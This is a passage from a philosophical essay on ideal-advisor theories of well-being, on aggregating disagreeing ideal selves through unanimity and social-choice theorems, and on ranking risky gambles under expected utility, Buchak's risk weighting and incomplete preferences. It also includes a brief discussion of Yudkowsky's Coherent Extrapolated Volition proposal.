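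Even an advisor who could survey every life would need some way to decide which was best for someone else. Shemmer imagines an advisor with a refined palate who wants expensive wine for himself but not for his actual self, who wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. This preference relies on a view about how much enjoyment is worth, but the theory was supposed to explain what is good for a person without assuming any such view. Telling the advisor to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

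Rosati separately worries that an ideal advisor may lack authority over the person being advised. Suppose a blunt man's advisor has to develop empathy to understand how much the man's remarks hurt his friends. If the man himself has no empathy, he may not care what this advisor wants for him, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't follow the advice of an imaginary self who is obsessed with it. Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals about what kind of person to become may conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals can count among her motives. This reply helps with a blunt man who would like to be kinder, but it gives one who is content to be blunt no reason to listen.

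### Living the lives in turn

Rosati's argument assumes that comparing two lives means occupying both points of view at once. Perhaps the ideal self could live them one after another instead. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a way to find out which ice cream someone likes best. She should clean her palate between flavours, be equally hungry for each and taste them in different orders. These precautions give her a more accurate idea of what each flavour is like for her.

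In a 1994 article, Sobel argued that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, but that living one can leave her unable to experience another without bias. He concluded that the best available method for comparing lives was to give the ideal self amnesia between them. She would live one life, forget it, live the next, and regain all her memories at the end.

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson set out four objections that Sobel raised to full-information theories. Sobel called one of them "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different ideal self for each moment, and these selves seem unlikely to all agree. Choosing the ideal self of one day is arbitrary, and combining them all requires some way of weighing a preference she would have at thirty against one she would have at sixty.

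Two objections concern the amnesia. Someone who suddenly remembers a life as a nun, along with lives as a gambler and a soldier, may be unable to judge what the convent was like for a woman who had known little else. The process might also drive the person remembering these lives insane. Requiring the ideal self to be sane doesn't solve this if anyone similar enough to the actual person would go mad.

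Finally, after such a rich existence, the ideal self might decide that her ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. She could be making the same mistake as someone who judges a future life with a severe brain injury by how much worse it would be than her present life, instead of by how good it would be.

Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether these objections threaten Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an artificial intelligence could work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. They point out that the proposal needs a reasonably accurate way to *discover* what is good for someone, whereas Sobel was attacking theories that *define* it. A way of discovering what is good can still be useful despite some errors that would make a definition wrong.

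Muehlhauser and Williamson then consider a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. It replaces the one ideal self who lives many lives with many versions of the person, each developed from a different starting time or along a different path. The versions vote on what she should do and trade votes with each other, which combines their voices. Nobody needs amnesia, because no member lives more than one life. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the worry about an advisor who looks down on ordinary lives may still apply. They add that no member has the experience to compare her own life with all the others, and that a parliament chosen at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane.

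The parliament is a reasonable way to reach a decision, but it doesn't show that an ideal self has a complete ranking, because it replaces her with a committee and uses the committee's voting rule to fill any gaps in her preferences. In a comment on the post, one reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept it as the final answer to conflicts between people.

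Other readers replied to Sobel that the advisor who thinks her counterpart would be better off dead may be making a familiar mistake about losses. In experiments, people typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, and they judge what counts as a loss or a gain by comparing it with their current position. Experimenters can exploit this tendency to produce circular preferences, so an idealisation that makes someone consistent should remove it. The ideal self would then no longer see an ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with her own. This is a good reply where the harsh verdict comes from that comparison, but a consistent advisor might still reach the same verdict for other reasons.

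Someone also challenged the claim that a person has to live a life to judge it. A heroin addict may think heroin is an excellent idea because he has experienced it, but most of us don't regard that as a reason to try it. Living a life can distort someone's judgment as well as inform it. So an ideal self might do better to judge some lives from outside, using the person's present concerns, and she wouldn't need to occupy conflicting points of view. She would still know less about what some lives are like, so this doesn't guarantee a verdict on every pair of lives.

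A theory shouldn't be more precise than its subject. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable for her. On this reading, much of what Rosati and Sobel say counts against a complete ranking but allows a reflective standard that leaves some outcomes unranked. If Rosati is right that an all-knowing self is impossible, that standard must do without one.

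Fumagalli distinguishes three theories, on which a person's welfare consists in satisfying her actual, informed or ideal preferences. Ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and Fumagalli calls the theory based on them "untenable". Informed preferences are those she can form from accurate information and considered judgments about her options. Preferences can count as informed even if they are based on incomplete information and are partly inconsistent. How much information she needs can also depend on the choice she faces.

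Greenie would then need good information about biology and banking, but not the experience of having lived as a banker. This avoids the demand that Rosati thinks nobody can meet. But it gives even less support to completeness, and a theory that allows some inconsistency can't guarantee transitivity either. Fumagalli's critics also say that nobody can decide which preferences are informed enough without making value judgments.

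### Filling the gaps

Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that there is no neutral method for turning an incomplete ranking into a complete one. They surveyed 2,050 Dutch adults about income, health and social relations, and let them answer "Don't know" when they couldn't compare their own situation with an alternative. About 26 percent gave that answer. These respondents tended to take longer to answer, which suggests difficulty rather than carelessness. The survey measured actual preferences, so it doesn't show that better-informed people would have the same gaps.

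The economists measure a person's well-being by her equivalent income, the income that would make a life with perfect health and social relations as good for her as the life she has. When her preferences are incomplete, there is a range of such incomes that she finds neither better nor worse than her present life. To rank everyone, a policymaker has to turn each range into one number. Burone and Decancq show that any method that meets four conditions must use the formula

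well-being = (1 − α) × bottom of the range + α × top of the range

for some α between 0 and 1. Two of the conditions say that people with the same range have the same well-being and that raising both ends never lowers it. Another says that a person with no gap gets exactly her equivalent income. The remaining condition requires a fixed rate for trading one end of the range against the other, and α is that rate. None of the conditions says what α should be.

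Suppose Anna's range runs from €1,000 to €3,000 a month and Bert's from €1,500 to €1,800. Anna is worse off if α is 0, because only the bottom of each range counts, while Bert is worse off if α is 1, because only the top counts. The ranking reverses when α is about 0.29. This happens without Anna or Bert changing their minds, so someone else has to decide which of them gets priority for help.

The choice made a large difference in the Dutch data. Of the people in the bottom tenth when α was 0, only 42 percent were still there when α was 1. Under the seemingly cautious option of using the bottom of the range, two thirds of the people in the bottom tenth had answered "Don't know". They tended to have higher incomes and were ranked as badly off mainly because their ranges were wide.

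Some comparisons don't depend on α. If Clara's range runs from €2,000 to €3,200, both ends are higher than Anna's, so Clara is better off than Anna as long as the policymaker uses the same α for both. Her range lies entirely above Bert's, so she is better off than him even if the policymaker uses a different α for each. Burone and Decancq can rank these pairs without the further value judgment, but they need it to rank Anna and Bert.

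### Choosing without a complete ranking

Greenie doesn't need a complete ranking to choose a career, because she can follow the rule that an option is permissible if no other available option is better. If she can choose between biology, banking and the same banking job with an extra €500 a year, the rule excludes the lower-paid banking job, because the higher-paid one is better, and permits the other two options. A rule requiring her to choose the best option would give her no answer, because neither of those two is at least as good as the other.

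When there are finitely many options and the ranking is transitive, at least one option is always permissible. This can fail if the ranking contains a cycle. If Maurice is choosing among all three holidays, each is worse than another, so the rule forbids them all.

Greenie can follow the rule at every choice and still end up worse off. Suppose she has the better-paid job at the bank and gives it up for biology. A year later the bank offers her the job at the original, lower salary, and she takes it. The rule permits both moves, because neither version of the bank job is comparable with biology. But she ends up with the same bank job at lower pay.

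Unlike Maurice, Greenie had no preference that led her to make either move. She can avoid the result by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, but then her choices depend on her past. She would have to turn down the lower-paid job, even though a biologist with the same options and the same ideal self who had never worked at the bank could accept it.

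## Combining ideal selves who disagree

Greenie's ideal self had no preference between two careers. Several ideal selves raise a different problem, because each may have a firm preference and these may conflict. The ideal selves may belong to different people, or to one person if what she ends up wanting depends on the order in which she learns things. A theory with several ideal selves needs either an argument that they would all agree or a rule for combining their rankings into one.

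### Would fully rational people agree?

Michael Smith argued that ideal selves would agree. On his account, a desire is rational only if the person has a justification for it that other people could also recognise as one. Adler spells out how this could lead to agreement. Suppose you and I have the same full information, reason equally well and know this about each other, but we want different policies. I can't claim that my desire is justifiable to you, because you have the same information and reason as well as I do, yet you don't share it. So my desire isn't rational, and two fully rational people could never disagree in this way.

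Because Smith counts a person's tastes among her circumstances, a beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to visit a good wine bar if he preferred wine. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replies that people also have ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach is willing to eat it in a situation where he likes it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. For their desires to converge, fully rational people would therefore have to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and share those ideals, including personal ones such as dressing fashionably whether or not one feels like it.

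Smith gave two arguments that there can't be reasons for action without this much agreement. The first is that people would otherwise talk past each other, since "reason" would mean *reason for me* when I use the word and *reason for you* when you do. Sobel answers that we can both discuss what *you* have reason to do, and one of us can be wrong about it. Smith's second argument is that a person's reasons would depend on whatever desires she happened to start with, which seems arbitrary. But a preference for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in the same way, and it still gives someone a reason to choose chocolate. Sobel sees no confusion in thinking that all reasons might be like that.

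Adler's objection concerns the concept of rationality. A tradition going back to Hume treats rationality as purely formal. A rational person's preferences have to fit together, for example by being transitive, but she may prefer anything at all, including the destruction of the world to the scratching of her finger. Requiring impartiality does little to produce agreement. Sarah, setting aside her own position in society, may favour far higher taxes for the sake of equality, and justify this by saying that equality fits the deepest values her parents taught her. Someone with different parents can justify lower taxes in the same way. To force agreement, Smith has to exclude justifications that refer to the person's own values, and nothing in the ordinary concept of rationality clearly excludes them.

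Smith could reply that rationality has features that people who use the term don't notice, just as people used the word "water" without knowing about H₂O. Adler grants that someone could reasonably believe this. The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) offers Smith more support by arguing that fully coherent sets of desires are as likely to converge as fully coherent sets of a priori beliefs, which people can justify without experience. One weakness in this comparison is that truth can explain why careful people's beliefs converge, but a reflective standard can't assume an independent truth about what to want.

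In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his original route "leads to a dead end". He still thinks morality is objective, but now hopes to derive it from what it is to be an agent who can know the world and satisfy desires in it. Until someone completes such an argument, it's safer not to assume that ideal selves agree.

*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that because Smith's original account required unanimity among fully rational people, a single rational holdout could threaten the existence of moral facts. Adler sees no need for such an extreme result. If the advisors disagree about taxes but all prefer a world without torture, a theory can rank the world without torture as better and leave the tax question open.

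### Adler's conditions

Adler asks which rule could turn the advisors' moral preferences into facts about what is morally better. He assumes a finite group of at least two advisors who are rational, well informed and impartial. Their rankings must be transitive but may have gaps, and the same goes for the collective ranking. An advisor weakly prefers one option to another if she either strictly prefers it or is indifferent between them. The rule has to meet four conditions:

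- Weak Pareto: if every advisor strictly prefers x to y, then x is better than y.
- Intermediate Pareto: if every advisor weakly prefers x to y, then x is at least as good as y.
- Anonymity: if the advisors swap rankings among themselves, the collective ranking stays the same.
- Independence: how x compares with y depends only on how each advisor compares x with y.

The two Pareto conditions are hard to reject if the advisors' preferences *make* things better, because then the advisors can't all be wrong about what is better. Anonymity has a similar basis, since if the advisors were only judging an independent moral truth, some of them might be more reliable and deserve more weight.

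Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the Pareto principle applies equally whether or not people have the same reasons for agreeing. A bishop may support separating church and state because he expects it to strengthen the church, and an atheist because she expects it to weaken it. Their agreement looks like poor evidence for the policy, since at least one of them is mistaken. Fully informed advisors would know the effect on the church, so their agreement couldn't depend on a mistake about it. They could still agree because of different values, but this seems less troubling, since knowing the facts wouldn't lead either to withdraw support.

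Adler also considers what happens if the rule has to work for every combination of rankings, an assumption called Universal Domain. The assumption is implausible when three options differ only in whether nobody, ten babies or 100,000 babies are tortured, since it is hard to believe that an ideal advisor would rank the last one first. It is more plausible when the options involve different kinds of harm, such as injury, loss of liberty and pain, because ordinary people rank these in many ways.

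### Three advisors and four policies

Suppose three advisors, Iris, Jon and Kim, are comparing four policies. Policy x mainly promotes happiness, y liberty and z health, while w wastes the money.

| Advisor | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | x | y | z | w |
| Jon | y | z | x | w |
| Kim | z | x | y | w |

Majority vote is an obvious way to combine these rankings. Iris and Kim prefer x to y, so x beats y by two votes to one. Iris and Jon prefer y to z, so y beats z. But Jon and Kim prefer z to x, so z beats x, and the majority's ranking goes in a circle. Each advisor's ranking is consistent, so making the advisors more rational wouldn't remove the circle.

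The Unanimity Rule avoids this circularity. On this rule, one option is at least as good as another exactly when every advisor weakly prefers it. So an option is better if every advisor weakly prefers it and at least one strictly prefers it. Two options are equally good if every advisor is indifferent between them. In all other cases they are incomparable, so a single dissenting or undecided advisor can prevent a comparison.

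In the example, x, y and z are all better than w, but no two of those three are comparable. If a person may choose any option that isn't worse than another available one, she may choose any of the three. The advisors have ruled out wasting the money, but they haven't helped her choose among the remaining options.

Adler proves that if there are more than two options and every combination of rankings is possible, the Unanimity Rule is the only rule that meets his four conditions. With just two options, majority vote also meets them, because a circular ranking needs at least three options. The result is ironic for Smith, who tried to get agreement by making rationality demanding. Adler lets the advisors disagree in any way they like, and finds that two options can be compared only if the advisors agree on how to rank them.

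### Why only unanimity works

Three advisors and the options x, y and z are enough to show how the proof works. The main step shows that nobody can overrule a strict preference. Suppose instead that y is at least as good as x in the combined ranking, even though Iris strictly prefers x.

1. By Universal Domain, z can go anywhere in the rankings. Let Iris rank x first, z second and y last. Jon and Kim keep their views about x and y but put both above z.
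2. Everyone now prefers x to z, so x is better than z by weak Pareto. Nobody has changed her mind about x and y, so by Independence y is still at least as good as x. By transitivity, y is better than z.
3. But Iris prefers z to y. Jon and Kim have therefore beaten her on that pair, and by Independence they will do so whenever the three of them have these preferences about y and z.
4. Their power spreads to other pairs. Suppose Jon and Kim rank x above y and y above z, while Iris puts both x and z above y. Then x is better than y because all three agree, and y is better than z because Jon and Kim beat Iris. So x is better than z, whatever Iris thinks about x and z. Similar steps cover all the remaining pairs.
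5. By Anonymity, any two advisors must have the same power as Jon and Kim, so any two who agree always win. But this produces the majority circle from the table, which transitivity forbids.

If even one advisor strictly prefers x to y, then y can't be at least as good as x. Intermediate Pareto makes x at least as good as y whenever all the advisors weakly prefer x. If the advisors have complete rankings, these two results together are the Unanimity Rule.

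The argument needs one more step to cover cases where Iris can't compare two outcomes. Suppose x came out at least as good as y in the collective ranking even though Iris couldn't compare them. Adler shows that if the advisors compare y with z just as they compare x with y, then y must also come out at least as good as z. By transitivity, x is at least as good as z. But Iris may strictly prefer z to x even though she can't compare either with y. The collective ranking would then overrule her strict preference, which the main step has shown is impossible.

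### Arrow and Weymark

Adler's theorem is related to an impossibility result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow asked how to turn people's rankings into one social ranking and required all the rankings to be complete as well as transitive. He showed that with at least three options and at least two people, any rule that satisfies Universal Domain, weak Pareto and Independence makes somebody a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

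Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept transitivity but let the social ranking have gaps, meaning pairs of options that are left unranked. He found that Arrow's other conditions then produce an oligarchy, which is a dictator if it has only one member. Whenever all members of the oligarchy strictly prefer one option to another, the social ranking places that option higher, but if any two members have opposite strict preferences, the two options are unranked. If Anonymity holds, the oligarchy must include everyone, and with a stronger Pareto condition Weymark obtains the Unanimity Rule. Adler reaches the same rule with weaker Pareto conditions and also allows gaps in the individual rankings.

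Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power widely and having a nearly complete ranking. A dictator leaves few gaps in the ranking, because options can go unranked only if he is indifferent between them. Giving everyone a veto leaves many more. The Unanimity Rule avoids a dictator by giving up completeness, so it doesn't refute Arrow's theorem.

One could instead keep completeness by treating every unresolved disagreement as a tie, but options tied in this way can't always be equally good. Suppose Iris ranks x above y above z, while Jon ranks z above x above y. They agree that x is better than y but disagree about the other two pairs, so y is tied with z, and x is tied with z. If y and z were equally good, x would be better than z, because it is better than y. Weymark notes that if no advisor is indifferent between any options, the same options remain unbeaten whether one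 treats disagreements as ties or as incomparability. Incomparability is the more accurate description, because a small improvement to one option needn't end the disagreement.

Relaxing transitivity further doesn't remove the vetoes. Blair and Pollak (1982) required only that the relation "better than" never go in a circle. They proved that when there are more options than people, someone must be able to veto at least a certain share of the pairwise verdicts, and that this share approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

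### Ways to get more comparisons

The Unanimity Rule may seem to leave too many options unranked. If one ideal advisor prefers a world with more torture, the rule can't rank the world with less torture as better. To rank more options, a theorist has to reject one of the theorem's assumptions.

The mildest change is to limit how the advisors can disagree. Suppose they are choosing a tax rate, and each has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. With an odd number of advisors who have complete rankings of this kind, majority preferences never form a cycle. If their favourite rates are 20, 30 and 50 percent, a majority prefers 30 to either of the others. The rankings of happiness, liberty and health don't fit this pattern, because however x, y and z are arranged in a line, some advisor likes the middle one least.

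This helps if there is good reason to think that ideal disagreements are so orderly. But Adler finds it plausible that the same pattern of preferences should produce the same pattern of verdicts, whatever the options are. Suppose also that for every set of options there is another set of the same size about which the advisors could disagree in any way. The Unanimity Rule must then apply to those other sets, and therefore also to the sets about which disagreement is orderly. A theorist who wants to use majority vote for taxes has to explain why a different rule should apply to them.

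Dropping Independence allows us to use the Borda rule, which gives each option points for its place in every advisor's ranking. If first place in the table earns three points, second two, third one and fourth none, then x, y and z get six points each and w gets none. So the Borda rule treats x, y and z as equally good, while the Unanimity Rule leaves them incomparable. In other cases, the Borda rule ranks one option above another where the Unanimity Rule can't compare them, but irrelevant options can then affect the result.

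Suppose there are five advisors. Three rank happiness above liberty above health, and the other two rank liberty above health above happiness. If first place earns two points, second place one and third place none, liberty gets seven points and happiness six. Suppose the last two advisors then decide that happiness is better than health. Happiness rises to eight points and overtakes liberty, although nobody has changed her mind about how happiness compares with liberty. Adler finds it odd that the comparison of two policies could depend on a third. But he accepts that someone could reasonably give up Independence if she found the Unanimity Rule's many gaps even harder to believe.

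Strengths of preference would also provide more information. If Iris only slightly prefers x to y while Jon thinks x far worse, it is natural to let Jon's view count for more. But Weymark, drawing on work by the economist Amartya Sen, points out that measuring each person's strengths of preference separately isn't enough. If they can't be compared between people, and Independence still holds, the same results follow.

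Adler doubts that moral preferences have comparable strengths. It makes sense to say that treating Ron's chronic headaches would improve his life more than a larger television would, but it sounds strange to say that banning factory farms would give Phyllis, who believes in animal rights, more *moral satisfaction* than it would give Francine, who doesn't. This is a good reason not to treat moral views like personal benefits, but it doesn't show that they have no strengths. People do say that murder is much worse than theft, and ideal advisors could say so too. It is harder to compare Jon's "much worse" with Iris's, which a theory that adds up utilities has to do.

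### Several ideal selves of one person

When all the advisors are versions of the same person, the Unanimity Rule has the advantage that counting extra selves with the same preferences doesn't change the result. Greenie has countless possible ideal selves, many of them nearly identical. Under majority vote, counting a hundred slightly different bankers as a hundred selves instead of one could change the result. The disadvantage of the Unanimity Rule is that a single eco-terrorist among the ideal selves can prevent a peaceful campaign from being better for Greenie than a bombing.

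Greenie might want to give the terrorist less weight. That means giving up Anonymity, which has less appeal here anyway, since some selves may be closer to Greenie than others. If she keeps the other conditions and the number of selves is finite, Weymark's theorem implies that some group of selves forms an oligarchy, in which each member has a full veto. Greenie can't simply give the terrorist a tenth of a vote, because the terrorist is either in the group, where she can block a comparison by herself, or outside it, where she can't affect a comparison on which all the members strictly agree.

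### Acting only where wishes agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes a very powerful AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes cohere. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, it would leave options open and wait for people to decide. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to work out, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

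In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherence depends on how many people agree, how strongly they feel and how settled their views are. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. One eccentric therefore can't block everything, as they could under the Unanimity Rule, but the AI has to compare strengths of preference between people. Yudkowsky gave no formula for doing this, and he described some of his measures as ad hoc.

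He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but was probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This caution is sensible when the AI can prevent a bad outcome and leave everything else to people. It is harder to apply when the AI can prevent w only by choosing x, y or z. Iris, Jon and Kim all want it to prevent w, but they disagree about which of the three it should choose.

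## Ranking gambles

People choose outcomes only by choosing acts, and most acts have several possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that her fully informed self would prescribe the complete cure.

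To give Jill advice she can use, her ideal self has to set aside its own knowledge of the drugs and compare lotteries. Prescribing A makes relief very likely, while B gives an even chance of a cure or a death. As with the petrol bottle, ranking the outcomes doesn't settle which lottery is better.

A ranking of outcomes does settle some comparisons between lotteries. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe two bets on a fair coin. One pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. Anyone who likes money should take the first, even though the second pays more on tails, because the first offers an even chance of $4 or $2 and the second offers an even chance of $3 or $1. This follows from the principle of Stochastic Dominance, on which one lottery is better than another if, for every outcome, it gives at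 least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. The principle doesn't rank Jill's two drugs, because drug A gives a better chance of at least some relief and drug B gives a better chance of a full cure.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what it takes to rank all lotteries by expected utility. They used four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries instead of outcomes. The other two, for lotteries L, M and N, are:

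- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then a gamble between L and N is better than M if the chance of L is close enough to 1, and worse than M if that chance is close enough to 0.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a gamble that gives L with some probability above zero, and otherwise N, is at least as good as the same gamble with M in place of L.

Their theorem is that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high.

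Suppose Greenie has settled on biology. Her best possible outcome is restoring a river system, her worst is spending years out of work, and a steady teaching job falls in between. Let the best outcome have utility 1 and the worst have utility 0. Her ideal self is indifferent between the teaching job and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst, so the teaching job has utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst has an expected utility of 0.8, so her ideal self prefers it to the teaching job.

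The same method works for any other outcome between the best and the worst. Completeness and continuity guarantee that the ideal self finds some chance of the best outcome exactly as good as the intermediate one. Independence then lets us substitute that gamble for the outcome wherever it occurs. For example, an even chance of teaching or unemployment becomes a 35 percent chance of the best outcome. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility, and a higher chance is better.

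The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If the worst outcome has utility −50 and the best has utility 100, teaching has 55 and the 80 percent gamble has 70, and the ranking stays the same. A utility of 0.7 also doesn't mean that teaching is 70 percent as good as restoring the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may think an outcome with twice as much total welfare is twice as good without giving it twice the utility. If utility is the square root of welfare, an outcome with welfare 49 has utility 7 and an outcome with welfare 100 has utility 10. A certain welfare of 49 is then exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of 100 and a 30 percent chance of zero, although the gamble has an average welfare of 70. So the ideal self can be cautious about welfare and still satisfy the axioms, as long as her caution fits a single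 utility function.

### The Allais choices

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published a problem for independence. Someone holds one of a hundred numbered tickets, each equally likely to be drawn, and must choose first between gambles P and Q, then separately between R and S.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
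| Q | nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| R | €1 million | €1 million | nothing |
| S | nothing | €5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer P to Q, because P makes them rich for certain. They also prefer S to R, because the chances of winning are about the same and S has a much larger prize. But on tickets 12–100, P pays the same as Q, and R pays the same as S. On the other eleven tickets, P pays the same as R, and Q pays the same as S. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers P to Q to prefer R to S.

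No assignment of utilities can fit both preferences, because preferring P requires 0.11 × u(€1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u(€5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and preferring S requires it to be smaller.

One way to defend these preferences is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than winning nothing in a long-shot lottery. If these are different outcomes, the preferences don't violate independence. Redescribing outcomes also made Maurice's holiday preferences transitive, and it needs the same limits here. This defense doesn't cover someone who expects no regret and simply values a guarantee.

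The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends such a person by changing the formula. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, her risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = utility of the worse outcome + r(p) × (utility of the better outcome − utility of the worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The function r runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much weight a person gives to the chance of doing better than the minimum. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of doing better counts for only a quarter. With more than two outcomes, each further improvement is weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

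Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, winning a million has utility 1 and winning five million has utility 2, and let r(p) = p². Then P is worth 1, and Q is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. R is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and S is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. So Buchak's formula ranks P above Q and S above R, as Allais's subjects do. With the same utilities, expected utility ranks Q above P and S above R.

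Buchak thinks a guaranteed million is a feature of P as a whole, which a ticket-by-ticket comparison misses. Her theory also satisfies Stochastic Dominance, so it never recommends an option with worse chances all round. But a person who follows it can lose money. Suppose she holds Q and pays €1 to exchange it for P. The organiser then announces whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets a million, as she would have with Q, and has wasted €1. If it is, she can keep a certain million or pay another €1 to have Q back, which now gives a 10/11 chance of five million. By Buchak's formula that chance is worth about 1.65, so she pays. Whatever her ticket, she ends up with what Q would have paid her, less €1 or €2.

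She could avoid this by resolving to keep P, if a rational person can stick to a plan she would now prefer to drop. Francis and Gustafsson aren't persuaded by Allais's choices, partly because Gustafsson has constructed a money pump against them. Full information doesn't settle the dispute, since the person choosing already knows all the odds and prizes. A theorist who wants ideal selves to maximise expected utility has to count independence as part of reasoning well, and Buchak's followers will say that good reasoning doesn't require it.

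### Whose attitude to risk?

Greenie's ideal self would give up the teaching job for anything better than a 70 percent chance of restoring the river. Suppose Greenie herself would insist on more than 90 percent. If someone offers her an 80 percent chance, she wants to refuse and her ideal self wants to accept.

The case for following Greenie is that her caution seems more like a taste than a mistake. If several attitudes to risk are rational, idealisation has nothing to correct in hers. Her ideal self may also be a poor model, because someone who knows everything never has to wait for the result of a gamble and may find it easy to be bold on behalf of someone who does.

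On the other hand, Greenie may insist on 90 percent because she can picture unemployment more vividly than the restored river, or because she treats the teaching job as something she already has and would lose. Her attitude might change if someone described the same odds as chances of success instead of failure. We defer to her ideal self about outcomes because it doesn't make such mistakes, and people make them at least as often in choices about risk.

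A sensible compromise is to ask whether a person's caution rests on a mistake, the same test that separated the desire for what was in the petrol bottle from Irina's craving for pickles. If Greenie's caution rests on the false belief that biologists who lose their jobs never find another, her advisor can disregard it. If she knows the facts, has imagined both outcomes equally well and still wants a secure minimum, her advisor should take that preference as given. This fits Railton's question, since A+ asks what to want in A's position, which includes A's attitude to risk. The test won't settle every case, because people often can't tell whether their caution rests on a mistake.

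Buchak's theory makes it easier to combine the two attitudes than von Neumann and Morgenstern's does, because it separates the value of outcomes from the weight of chances. Greenie could take her utilities from her ideal self and supply her own r. Suppose the ideal self gives teaching a utility of 0.49 and uses r(p) = p². It is still indifferent between teaching and a 70 percent chance of the river, and it values an 80 percent chance at 0.64. If Greenie gives an 80 percent chance a weight of only 0.4, she should keep the teaching job. Under expected utility theory, a single number reflects both how good teaching is and how cautious the person is. Respecting Greenie's caution would mean giving teaching a utility of 0.9, which might also bring in her mistakes about what teaching is like.

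### A set of utility functions

The example so far assumes that Greenie's ideal self can name the exact chance of restoring the river that would make up for losing the teaching job, but the ideal self may be unable to do this. It may be sure that a 50 percent chance isn't enough and that a 90 percent chance is, but have no settled preference at 80 percent.

In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a *set* of utility functions represents such a person's ranking of lotteries if there are finitely many outcomes and the ranking satisfies transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. L is at least as good as M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. L is better if, in addition, at least one function gives it a higher expected utility. If some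 functions favour L and others favour M, the two are incomparable.

Suppose the functions all assign 1 to the river and 0 to unemployment, but the utility they assign to teaching ranges from 0.6 to 0.85. The 80 percent gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 on every function. Teaching has a higher utility than that on some functions and a lower one on others, so the two options are incomparable. They are still incomparable if the chance rises to 81 percent. At 90 percent the gamble is better on every function, and at 50 percent teaching is. If Greenie follows the rule that an option is permissible unless another is better, she may choose either option at 80 percent.

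This works like the Unanimity Rule with utility functions in place of advisors, though all the functions belong to one ideal self. A theorist could get a complete ranking by averaging 0.6 and 0.85, but the ideal self's preferences give no reason to choose the average over any other number in the range. In this example, only the values are imprecise, and the probabilities are exact.

### Hare's sealed boxes

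In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) found a case in which incomparable prizes lead to conflicting advice. In his version, a coin toss decides which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, and one box also contains a dollar. Greenie's careers can serve as the prizes, since her ideal self has no preference between biology and banking, even if one pays an extra €500 a year.

| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
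|---|---|---|
| Left | Biology | Banking |
| Right | Banking + €500 | Biology + €500 |

Both envelopes give an even chance of each career, but the right one adds €500, which is an obvious reason to take it. Every utility function in the set assigns the right envelope a higher expected utility. However the function ranks the careers, the difference is half the value of the bonus in one career plus half its value in the other, which is positive. Hare leans towards a view he calls prospectism, on which an option is permissible if and only if it maximises expected utility on at least one coherent way of filling the gaps in a person's preferences. On this view, Greenie has to take the right envelope.

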